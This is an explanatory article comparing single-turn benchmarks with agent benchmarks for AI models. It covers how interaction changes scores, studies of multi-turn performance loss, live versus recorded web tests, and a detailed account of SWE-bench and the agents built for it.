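# Testing AI agents on whole tasks: what SWE-bench, ARC-AGI-3 and similar benchmarks add to single-turn tests

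## How single-turn tests and agent tests work

Benchmarks are fixed sets of problems that developers and outside researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. In a single-turn test, the model gives one answer to one prompt, and the score depends only on that answer. In an agent test, the model takes a series of actions, such as running commands, clicking links or making moves in a game. It sees the result of each action before choosing the next, and its score depends on what it has achieved by the end. Agent tests have multiplied as people increasingly use models to repair software or operate a computer for them. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, count more than 200 new agent benchmarks since 2024.

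Researchers use both kinds of test for programming. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known single-turn test, HumanEval, along with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. In each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the model receives the opening line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do. One problem is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting positions from zero. Its description includes examples, such as a result of 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1. The model writes the rest of the function and stops. A program then runs the function on prepared cases, an average of 7.7 per problem, and the answer counts as correct only if it passes them all.

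The model gets no feedback on its function, so a small slip can make it fail the whole problem, although a programmer would have run the code, read the error message and fixed the slip in seconds. Chen and colleagues wrote that real programming often involves trying several approaches and fixing bugs. They approximated this by drawing many answers to each problem and checking whether any of them passed. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one answer each and 70.2% with a hundred. But a hundred blind attempts are a poor substitute for one attempt with feedback, because the model can't use the errors in one attempt to improve the next.

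Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* outlines a task in which an agent has to fix a bug in a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project. The bug lets people log in with an empty password. The prompt describes the bug, but the agent has not yet read the code that contains it. The agent has to find the faulty line and fix it without breaking anything else.

### From prompt to score

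In a single-turn test, the tester takes an item from the test set, puts it in a prompt, collects the model's answer and compares the answer with a key. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic and professional subjects, is one of the simplest examples. According to *LangProBe* (2025), each prompt contains a question and four options, the key is a letter from A to D, and an answer is right if it matches the key.

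The grader is the procedure that decides whether an answer is correct. In MMLU, it compares the model's letter with the correct one. In HumanEval, it runs the model's code, because many different programs can do the same job and comparing them with one reference solution would fail most of them. Chen and colleagues found in their own data that wrong programs often resembled the reference solution more closely than correct ones did. A test can have a fairly elaborate grader and still be single-turn, because the model finishes its answer before the grader starts.

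An agent test puts a loop between the task and the grader. With the login bug, it might run like this. The model reads the task and replies with an action, say a request to list the files that deal with logins. Software around the model carries out the request and returns an observation, here the list of file names. The software adds both to the history, and the model reads the updated history before it chooses again: open a file, change a line, run the project's own tests. After *t* steps the model is working from

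task, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ

where each *a* is an action and each *o* the observation that followed. Nobody wrote this input in advance. Two models that start from the same task will soon be reading different histories, because each has made its own choices, and an early mistake stays in the record on which later decisions rest.

The loop stops when the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or text. The grader checks the state the agent has left behind only after the loop stops. In Anthropic's example, two of the tests check that the repaired system rejects empty and missing passwords.

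The model is the trained network, which takes in text or images and produces text. It cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the software around the model that supplies prompts and tools, carries out actions and controls what information the model keeps between steps. The agent is the model and harness together. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and observes, such as a repository with a command line, a website or a game. The trajectory is the full record of actions and observations in one attempt. Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the system that hands out tasks, runs the graders and adds up the scores, while Shi and colleagues reserve "harness" for the software around the model, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI.

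The last distinction is between what an agent reports and what it has done. In Anthropic's example, a travel agent ends its trajectory by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation. A single-turn grader would check only the closing message, so it could not determine whether the flight had been booked.

### Reasoning, conversation, tools and action

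Current models reason at length, hold conversations and use tools. These activities make different demands on a model, and any of them is easily mistaken for agency.

A test is still single-turn if the model reasons at length before giving its one answer. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, on which specialists in the field score about 65%. A model may write pages of reasoning and revise its answer several times before choosing a letter, but it works only from the prompt and its training, and it gets no outside feedback that could reveal a mistake.

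In a conversation of several turns, a model has to keep track of what it and the user have said. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) cites MT-Bench, a test of open-ended chat across several turns in which a second model judges the replies. The model being tested has nothing to operate, and its replies have no effect beyond the conversation. τ-bench also includes a conversation, with a model playing the customer, but it is an agent test because the agent works at a shop's or an airline's service desk and has tools that alter orders and bookings.

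FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that a model answers with the help of tools. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model may run Python code while it thinks, within a budget of a million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and then submits one answer. The Python tool serves as a calculator and keeps nothing, including variables, between calls. FrontierMath goes beyond a strict single-turn test because the model sees results and acts on them, but the question and the correct answer stay the same whatever the model does with the tool.

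The clearest agent tests have the agent change an environment. In WebArena, for example, an agent uses a browser to work on simulated websites. If the task is to place an order, the grader checks the site's records for the order, because a confirmation page could appear even if no order was recorded.

Some benchmarks fall between single-turn tests and agent tests. BrowseComp consists of questions whose answers are on the open web and are hard to find but easy to verify. The agent submits a short answer, as in an exam, and changes nothing on the web. But it can hardly succeed without searching, and what it should search for next depends on what it has already found, so it seems right to count BrowseComp as an agent test, with the web as the environment the agent explores.

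### Agentic, non-agentic and modified-agentic

Shi and colleagues converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format, Harbor, so that any agent could attempt any of them. Each Harbor task consists of an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution. The researchers also sorted the benchmarks into three classes.

Agentic benchmarks are designed for a model that interacts with files, a browser or other tools over many steps. They either cannot be run without that interaction or are not meant to be. Non-agentic benchmarks require an answer from the prompt alone, and tools would not meaningfully change what they measure. Modified-agentic benchmarks began as single-turn tests, but their results change measurably when the model has an environment to work in. Most are coding tasks, where a model with a terminal can run the function it has just written, read the error message and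 fix a mistake that would otherwise have made its answer wrong.

The modified-agentic class matters because it separates the problem from the way it is tested. The same text can be used as a single-turn test or an agent test, with different scores. This also happens outside ordinary programming exercises. Shi and colleagues adapted Reasoning Gym, a collection of computer-generated reasoning problems, by having agents write code to work out the answers. Scores were substantially higher than when models answered directly.

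An environment does not always make such a difference. In the Harbor version of GPQA Diamond, the agent has a container (a sealed-off virtual computer) and a command line, but its task is still to pick one of four letters. It writes the letter to a file, and a script compares the file with the answer key.

The classes, however, rest on two different criteria. The non-agentic class depends on what a benchmark measures, and the modified-agentic class on whether the score changes, so a benchmark can meet both conditions. Shi and colleagues give Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, as an example of a non-agentic benchmark. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, labels its score on this exam "w/ tools", which suggests that tools make a difference. The classification is useful as a first sorting, but anyone comparing two scores still has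 to check whether both models had the same tools.

### How the two kinds of test developed

By 2021, the field had MMLU and HumanEval, its standard single-turn tests of knowledge and programming. Agent tests already existed in text games, simulated households and simple web pages, but they did not mainly test general-purpose language models. Four benchmarks changed that in 2023, and *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) includes all four in its overview. AgentBench tested language models' reasoning and decisions in a range of environments. WebArena provided simulated websites. GAIA set tasks for a general assistant that require browsing and handling files, and SWE-bench used real problem reports from software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub.

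Single-turn tests are still used for practical reasons. Bousetouane, whose firm developed a harness for testing agents, grants that static benchmarks are standardized, repeatable and easy to compare across models. A researcher can repeat someone else's MMLU result with the same questions, prompt and answer key. Repeating an agent result also requires the same software versions, network access and time limits, and even those may not be enough. In GSO, a benchmark in which agents make existing code run faster, Shi and colleagues found that 13 of the 102 reference solutions failed their own test because running times vary from one run to the next.

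Agent tests also cost much more to run. An MMLU item takes one short prompt and a one-letter reply. Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on computing to run eight models, each in two harnesses, through 54 benchmarks. They then cut the collection to 82 hard tasks that others could afford to run. Running GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, through those tasks once still cost about $178, or a little over $2 a task.

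The weakness of a fixed set of questions is that models eventually solve them all. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, shows how fast this now happens. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* dates the first set to 1 July 2025, with 48 private problems and 2 public ones. The hardest problems in FrontierMath can take a specialist several days. Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market page, records a best score of 6.25% on the day of the announcement, or 3 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026 OpenAI announced 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or all but one of the 41 private problems then in the set. According to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath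 Tier 4* (量子位, 2026), AI models had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish strong models from one another.

Those scores come from different versions of the problem set. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 original problems and removed 7, so the early models faced some questions with faulty answer keys, and part of the later rise may come from the corrections. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 original private problems with their solutions. However, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 55% on the problems OpenAI had not seen and 25% on those it had, the opposite of what one would expect if access had inflated the score. Neither the corrections nor OpenAI's access comes close to explaining the rise from 6% to 98% in fourteen months.

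Agent tests can saturate just as quickly. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent has to learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of practical command-line tasks.

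## When a task needs interaction

Some tasks are as easy to do in one answer as in many steps, while others are hopeless for a solver that can't look around first. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams of AI agents with single agents and needed a rule for choosing suitable benchmarks. They call a task agentic when

(max_π E[R(τ)] − max_g E[R(g(x))]) / max_π E[R(τ)] > δ

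Here *x* is the task as the solver receives it, and *R* is the score, for instance 1 for success and 0 for failure. The interactive policy π is a rule for choosing each action from everything the agent has seen so far, and τ is the resulting trajectory. The function *g* turns the task directly into an answer. *E* is the average over the tasks and any chance events in the environment, and "max" is the best that any policy or function could achieve. The left-hand side is the gain from interaction, which is how far the best interactive solver outscores the best one-shot solver, as a share of the interactive solver's score. The threshold δ sets how large this gain must be and can differ from task to task.

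Kim and colleagues describe *g* as a single forward pass, which strictly means one run of the network, producing one token. But their formula takes the maximum over every possible function, including one that gives the same answers as a model that reasons for pages before it replies. The formula therefore applies to the comparison between single-turn tests and agent tests.

Suppose a solver has to say which of four files contains a setting, and the setting is equally likely to be in any of them. A solver that can't open the files can only guess, so it is right 25% of the time. An agent that opens the files is always right, so the gain is (1 − 0.25) / 1, or 0.75. If the agent may open only one file, it finds the setting a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among the other three. Its success rate falls to 50%, and the gain falls to (0.5 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 0.5. Because the gain is a share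 of the agent's success rate, it can be large even when agents rarely succeed. If the best agent solved 4% of tasks and the best one-shot solver 1%, the gain would again be 0.75.

Kim and colleagues also list three properties that an agentic benchmark must have: later actions depend on earlier observations, important information stays hidden until the agent looks for it, and the agent has to revise its strategy as evidence comes in. The four-file task has hidden information but hardly any strategy to revise, since an agent could open all the files in order. Debugging requires more revision, because a programmer who suspects one function and then sees it work correctly has to look for the fault elsewhere.

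A task does not need interaction just because it has many steps. A maze may take hundreds of moves, but a solver with an accurate map can write them all in advance, so interaction gains it nothing. One of Kim and colleagues' examples comes close to this. In PlanCraft, a benchmark based on Minecraft, an agent makes a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A solver that already knew the recipe could have given the last two actions at once.

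### Ideal solvers and real models

The formula gives a gain of zero on a fixed list of tasks, however much exploring a real solver would have to do. Each task has some answer that would pass, so a lookup table could pair every task with a passing answer. The table is a function, so it counts as a possible *g*, and it scores 100%. In the four-file example, the table fails only if someone moves the setting to a random file before each attempt. The definition therefore suits a process that keeps producing new tasks better than it suits a published set. A model that has memorised a benchmark's solutions is already a partial lookup table.

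One could exclude such tables by considering only what models can do without having seen the answers, but the result would then depend on the models. Kim and colleagues accept this. They note that GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, could become agentic if the model had a calculator. SWE-bench, which can also be run as a single-turn test with retrieved files in the prompt, might stop being agentic as models improve. They therefore chose benchmarks on which current models do poorly without interaction. This rule is sensible and practical, but it replaces the best possible solvers in the formula with existing ones.

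*Interactive Benchmarks* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much existing models gain from interaction. Six models were given 46 puzzles, each a short, strange story with a hidden explanation. When the models had to answer immediately, none solved any of the puzzles. They then had 20 turns to propose a solution or put yes-or-no questions to a judge, another model that knew the explanation. Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 puzzles (30.4%) and Qwen3-Max solved 2 (4.3%), but the measured gain is 1, the highest possible value, for both. The researchers had selected puzzles that require interaction, and the gain shows that these do, but it does not show how well a model interacts.

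In the same team's mathematics experiment, the 52 problems contained everything needed to solve them, so an ideal solver would gain nothing by asking questions. Yet the models' accuracy was roughly 20% to 50% lower when they spent about the same number of tokens on separate complete attempts than when they could ask the judge whether an intermediate step was right. The judge had the reference solution, however, so part of the advantage of asking came from help that a mathematician working on an open problem would not have.

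Feedback does not always help much. In another of Yue and colleagues' tasks, models had to recreate a web page from an incomplete description, with 20 rounds of yes-or-no feedback. Compared with a single-round attempt, Grok 4.1 Fast's score rose from 53.19 to 57.12, and Kimi K2's only from 48.88 to 49.03. Replacing the judge model had a much larger effect, lowering Grok's score from 57.22 to 31.28 in a separate check.

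### One instruction over several turns

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave models the same task information either all at once or over several messages. They took 600 complete instructions from single-turn benchmarks for code, database queries, calls to software tools, mathematics, table captions and summaries, and split each instruction into pieces. In one mathematics problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long Jay will take to prepare for a snowball fight, then gives the production rate, the target and the melting rate in later messages.

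Each model received the tasks in three forms: the original instruction, a single message that reworded it as a list of pieces, and a conversation in which another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores in the conversations were on average 39% lower than with the original instruction. Scores with the single list were only about 5% lower, so the rewording explains little of the drop. The conversations also gave the models an advantage, because they could try an answer after any message and the conversation ended as soon as one was correct.

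Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times to see whether the models had lost the ability to do it or had become less dependable. A model's score in its better runs, measured at the 90th percentile, fell by 16%. The gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled. The models often answered before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their early answers. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the problem.

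Repeating the facts at the end recovered only part of the lost performance. On four of the six kinds of task, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the facts were split across a conversation, 76.6 when the user also restated them all in a final message, and 90.9 when it received them in one message with no earlier conversation. The gap of about 14 points between the last two scores is good evidence that the earlier conversation itself lowered performance.

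Like MT-Bench, this experiment tests conversation rather than agents. An ideal solver would wait for the last piece of the instruction and do as well as if it had received the full instruction at once. The experiment therefore measures a loss in performance that Kim and colleagues' formula leaves out. The best interactive policy can never do worse than the best one-shot function, since it can ignore what it sees along the way, but a real model's own history can make it perform worse.

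Newer models still have the problem, but less severely. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on recent models and found that the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the split instructions on five models and scored them from 0 to 1. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. These losses are differences in score, not percentages of the original score, so they are not directly comparable with Laban's figures. Grok 4.5 had the best single-turn score, with complete instructions, but Luna lost less when the instructions were split.

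Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own replies cause the trouble. They replaced each of its earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.223 on calls to software tools and fell by 0.133 on code, perhaps because an early draft of a program is useful to build on. On tasks scored pass or fail, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, so removing all the earlier replies is a poor remedy.

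Training looks more promising. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to match their own single-turn behaviour in their final answers to split conversations, and found across five models that this kind of gap is "largely closeable". The gap is therefore a weakness in how developers have trained these models rather than a fixed feature of the tasks.

Agents also receive new information as they work, which can offset some of the loss. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), a system searched a document collection at every turn while the user revealed the question in pieces. Rewording the question as a set of pieces made the searches less effective, but repeated searching recovered part of that loss. With every search method, the system still ended up doing worse than when it had the whole question at the start.

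### Recorded pages and live websites

Web agents allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can test the same tasks on saved pages and on working sites. Mind2Web contains more than 2,000 tasks on 137 websites, with recordings of the pages people saw and the actions they took. In the offline test, a model predicts the next action from a saved page, and a grader compares the prediction with the recorded action. The next page always comes from the recording, whatever the model chose. The test is in effect a series of single-turn questions, and the model completes a task only if all its predictions match.

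Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) tried 90 of these tasks both ways in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, replacing some that no longer worked. On the live sites, a person watched the agent and judged whether it completed the task. They tested FLAN-T5-XL (a small model trained on Mind2Web), GPT-4, and their own agent SeeAct, which used GPT-4V to read screenshots.

| Model or agent | Live sites | Recorded pages, every action matches | Recorded pages, one mismatch allowed |
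|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 37.8% | 3.3% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4 | 13.3% | 1.1% | 12.2% |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 8.9% | 4.4% | 24.4% |

SeeAct completed 34 tasks on live sites but matched the whole recording on only 3. Zheng and colleagues explain that a task often has several workable routes, and the recording contains only one. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2025) therefore treats the strict offline score as a lower bound on an agent's real success rate.

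No simple adjustment corrects for this. If the recorded test allows one mismatch, FLAN-T5-XL scores 24.4%, almost three times its live score, while SeeAct still scores far below its live score. The ranking also changes, with GPT-4 behind FLAN-T5-XL on the recordings but ahead of it on live sites, though by only four tasks. SeeAct's lead on live sites is much larger, and none of it appears in the strict recorded scores.

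Recordings also go out of date. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% no longer worked or had outdated recordings. They built Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 live sites, and had people judge six agents. OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four each completed 28% to 31%.

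Developers had been reporting success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an earlier benchmark. Xue and colleagues showed that many of its tasks required little interaction, even though the benchmark also used live sites. They wrote a simple agent that made one Google search and looked for the answer on a page from the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks, but only 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web.

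An offline test can also keep the interaction if the researchers build a working copy of each site instead of saving single pages. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026) used such copies for 643 WebVoyager tasks. The five models with published live results scored 12.8 to 33.1 points lower on the copies. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite, but the grading was different. The new grader also checked the site's database, so an agent could no longer pass with an empty shopping cart or an unsubmitted booking. The developers had reported the live scores themselves, and the comparison can't separate the effect of stricter grading from that of moving offline.

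*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that web tests on simulated sites offer few kinds of interaction, tests on saved copies of real sites restrict exploration, and success on live sites is hard to check automatically because the sites keep changing.

### Agent situations as multiple-choice questions

A good static substitute would be valuable if interactive tests are this hard to run and repeat. In *AgentVQA*, Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026) built a static test, though they still treat tests in real or simulated environments as the gold standard. They made 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 23 datasets, 200 each on web agents, robotics, first-person video, games and spatial planning. A question might show a phone screen and a goal and offer four possible next actions. The model replies with one letter, so the tester needs no simulator or repeated runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest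 of the 22 models, with 58.5%.

The main evidence for the substitute is that it ranks models much as an interactive test does. Gupta and colleagues compared the spatial planning questions with SpatialWorld, a benchmark in which agents act in simulated environments. Across 12 models, the rank correlation was 0.895, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation was lower for the other four subjects. Non-interactive questions may therefore be enough to choose between models, provided they cover the same kind of task. But 12 models are a small sample, and readers cannot tell from a ranking how many tasks each agent would complete.

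Static questions also make it easier to find out what went wrong. Gupta and colleagues classed 78% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes on web questions as failures to locate the right element on the screen. In a full run, one such failure can lead to many others, and a researcher has to work back through the trajectory to find the first one.

But multiple-choice questions need exactly one correct answer, and agents often have several good options. In one candidate question, the goal was to delete a Lyft account on a phone. The intended answer was to open the Lyft app directly, but opening the full list of apps would also have worked. Human reviewers removed or repaired questions like this. Only about 22% of the original candidates remained after all the checks, and some of the others were dropped because they were faulty or too easy. In a live test, nobody would have had to decide which route was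 correct, because an agent that opened the list of apps could have continued from there.

Some of the questions include a history of earlier actions. Removing this history lowered the average performance of five models by about 10% on each of two source datasets, so these questions test whether a model can use it. But the history comes from someone else's run, and the model's answer has no effect on the next question.

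A snapshot can therefore underrate an agent that is good at recovering from mistakes. Zheng and colleagues describe GPT-4V detecting that a phone number was in the wrong format and proposing a correction, and Xue and colleagues found that Operator routinely rechecked its task and fixed search filters it had set wrongly. It can also overrate an agent that handles its own mistakes badly. The models in Laban and colleagues' experiment kept relying on wrong answers they had given earlier, which a question that supplies an error-free history would not have revealed.

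## SWE-bench: fixing an issue in a real code repository

Like HumanEval, *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) grades code by running tests. Its problems and tests both come from existing software projects on GitHub instead of being written for the benchmark.

### How a task is made

Each task begins with an issue, a post in which someone reports a bug or asks for a feature. To resolve it, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. The project's maintainers decide whether to merge the changes into the official version. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the 11,407 merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files.

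They then restored each repository to its state just before the fix, added the pull request's tests and ran them. After applying the rest of the pull request, they ran the tests again. They kept a candidate only if at least one test failed the first time and passed the second. They also dropped candidates that would not install, and those whose tests called a function introduced by the fix, since a solver would be unlikely to guess its name. This left 2,294 tasks, of which 850 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and only 11 from Flask, a smaller framework.

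Fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the fix and pass after it, check whether a new solution resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the fix, check that the solution doesn't break other features. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests. A solution counts only if it passes every test of both kinds.

The model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the repository, which averages about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. It can't see the reference fix or the new tests that came with it, but an agent can run the tests already in the repository. The average reference fix changes about 33 lines in one or two files, so a large part of the task is finding the code to change.

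### One task from start to finish

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built an agent for these tasks and published several complete trajectories. One concerns pylint, a program that checks Python code for mistakes. Pylint warns about comments that begin with a tag such as TODO, and its "notes" option lets users choose their own tags. According to the issue, pylint ignores tags that consist only of punctuation. The user had chosen the tags "YES" and "???" and run pylint on a file with the comments "YES: yes" and "???: no", but pylint warned only about the first.

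SWE-agent took 13 actions to fix this. The table groups them into steps and marks the ones that a single answer cannot contain.

| Step | What happened | Possible in a single answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | The prompt contained the report and the command that shows the bug | Yes |
| Reproduce the bug | The agent created a file with the two comments, ran pylint and got one warning instead of two | No |
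| Search the code | Two searches for "--notes" returned an error. A search for "notes" found 24 matches, 9 of them in one file | No |
| Read the code | The agent opened that file and scrolled to the lines that recognise tags | Only if the prompt already includes the file |
| Edit | The agent changed two lines | Yes, if the model has the code |
| Test the fix | The agent ran pylint again and got both warnings | No |
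| Submit | The agent deleted its test file and submitted a patch, a list of the lines to remove and add | Yes, except for the clean-up |

The fault was in a regular expression, a pattern that a program uses to recognise text. The pattern required the tag to be followed by a "word boundary", a point where a letter or digit meets some other kind of character. There is a boundary between the S of "YES" and the colon after it, but none between a question mark and a colon. The agent's new pattern accepts a tag unless a letter, digit or underscore comes right after it.

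For grading, a program takes a clean copy of the old repository, adds the tests from the pull request, applies the agent's patch and runs the tests. The patch passed. The reference fix is slightly stricter, because it requires the tag to be followed by a colon, a space or the end of the text. A comment that begins "TODO-list" would trigger a warning with the agent's pattern but not with the reference fix. Yang and colleagues point out that the agent's version may have side effects that the tests miss.

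A model with the right file in its prompt could have written the same two-line patch in one answer, but it could not have changed its search after an error or confirmed that the new pattern worked. Taking actions also creates new ways to fail. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the agent reproduced the bug and eventually found the right section of code. It then scrolled through a very long file until its budget ran out, and never submitted a patch.

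### From one answer to an agent

The 2023 benchmark did not require an agent because it graded only the patch, not how the solver produced it. Jimenez and colleagues began with the simplest method. A search program ranked the repository's files by the words they shared with the issue and put as many as would fit into the prompt. The model then wrote a patch in one go. Anthropic's Claude 2 had the best result in the original experiments, solving 1.96% of tasks.

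Finding the right code was only part of the difficulty. In almost half of the tasks, the search program found none of the files that the reference fix had edited when it had room for 27,000 tokens of files. With 50,000 tokens, Claude 2's score fell to 1.22%. When the researchers supplied exactly the files that needed editing, it still solved only 4.8% of the tasks. Hiding everything except the code around the edited lines raised this to 5.9%.

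Feedback could have exposed the mistakes behind some of the remaining failures. The grading software could apply only 43% of Claude 2's patches, because the others were malformed or did not match the code. SWE-Llama, a model that the researchers had trained on similar issues, edited the right function in the documentation tool Sphinx but ignored a setting that was supposed to control it. Its patch failed a test that turned the setting off. An agent could have tried both values before submitting.

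SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the tasks in 2024, more than six times Claude 2's score, but it used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Yang and colleagues also provide comparisons in which the model stays the same:

| Model | One answer from retrieved files | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% |

Kim and colleagues' formula, applied to these models instead of ideal solvers, gives a gain from interaction of 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.64 for Claude 3 Opus. Claude 3 Opus solved almost three times as many tasks as GPT-4 Turbo in a single answer, but fewer as an agent. Part of the reason may be that Yang and colleagues developed SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo.

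Malformed patches alone can't explain the improvement. Only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's one-answer patches could be applied, and just 5% or so of those solved the task. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo cost an average of $1.59 for each task it solved, compared with $0.13 for the one-answer method.

### What SWE-agent's interface changed

Yang and colleagues also let GPT-4 Turbo work in an ordinary Linux shell, where it typed the commands a programmer would use. On Lite, a subset of 300 mostly self-contained bug fixes, the model solved 2.67% when it had to give a single answer, 11% in the shell and 18% with SWE-agent. A little over half of the improvement came from giving the model a shell, and the rest came from SWE-agent's interface.

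The interface replaced some of the shell's commands with simpler ones. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, with line numbers. An edit command replaced a range of lines and immediately displayed the result, whereas many shell commands change a file without showing anything. If an edit introduced a syntax error, the software rejected it and showed the reason. If a search found more than 50 results, the software prompted the agent for a narrower query. To save space, the software reduced all but the five most recent observations to one line each.

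The researchers then changed these features one at a time. Without the edit command, the score on Lite fell from 18% to 10.3%, and without the syntax check it fell to 15%. Showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. A search tool that stepped through matches one by one, as text editors for people commonly do, lowered it to 12%, below the 15.7% the agent scored with no special search tool. Agents with this tool tended to inspect every match, which could use up their whole budget.

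### Fixed sequences and minimal harnesses

A model might not need to choose its own steps at all. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that the models of the time misused tools, explored badly and let one wrong step mislead them later. Their system, Agentless, takes every issue through the same three stages:

1. **Locate.** The model sees a list of the repository's files and picks suspicious ones, and a separate search adds others. The model then narrows these down to functions and finally to places to edit.
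2. **Repair.** The model writes 40 candidate patches.
3. **Check.** The system runs the project's existing tests and a new test, written by the model, that tries to reproduce the bug. It discards the patches that do worse and submits the most common of those that remain.

With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32% of the tasks in Lite at an average cost of $0.70 per task. SWE-agent with the same model solved 18.3% at $2.53 per task. Agentless beat every other open-source system in the comparison, but eight commercial systems did better, the best solving 43%.

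This was a serious objection to the 2024 agents that chose their own steps, but a weaker one to agent testing, because Agentless also works in several dependent steps. The code the model reads depends on the files it picked earlier, and the final patch depends on test results. The model does lose the freedom to decide what to do next. In Xia and colleagues' breakdown, commercial agents did better than Agentless on issues that gave no clue where the fault was, where one would expect that freedom to matter most.

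Running the tests made a moderate difference. Agentless solved 25.7% of the tasks when it submitted the most common patch, 27% when it also ran the existing tests, and 32% when it added tests written by the model. Most of its success therefore came from finding the code in stages and writing many candidate patches. Better checks could have raised the score further, since at least one of the 40 candidates was correct for 42% of the tasks.

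Later models have needed less help from a special interface or a fixed sequence of steps. The developers of SWE-agent also wrote mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model a shell and little else. Its project page, *mini-swe-agent*, reports 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks. The SWE-bench team now uses this harness to compare the models themselves.

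These scores are not directly comparable with those on Lite, but they suggest that the elaborate systems of 2024 mainly compensated for their models' weaknesses. Mini-SWE-agent keeps the basic loop of action and observation, so it is closer to SWE-agent than to Agentless, even though its design is the simplest of the three.

### Verified, Multimodal, Live and Pro

Lite made the benchmark cheaper to run, but it kept some poor tasks. Xia and colleagues read all 300 issues and found that 10% lacked information needed for the solution, while 4.3% contained the exact fix. OpenAI had similar concerns about the full benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions, unfair tests and unreliable set-ups. OpenAI released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench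 Verified in August 2024.

Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores that month because the tests still had flaws and there were signs that models had been trained on the solutions.

SWE-bench Multimodal has 517 tasks with visual elements, such as a screenshot of a badly drawn chart. In the original benchmark, 32% of the issues from matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, also contain images, and a model that reads only text misses what they show. SWE-bench-Live adds recently resolved issues, whose fixes are less likely to be in a model's training data. Jimenez and colleagues designed SWE-bench's collection process so that others could repeat it with newer issues.

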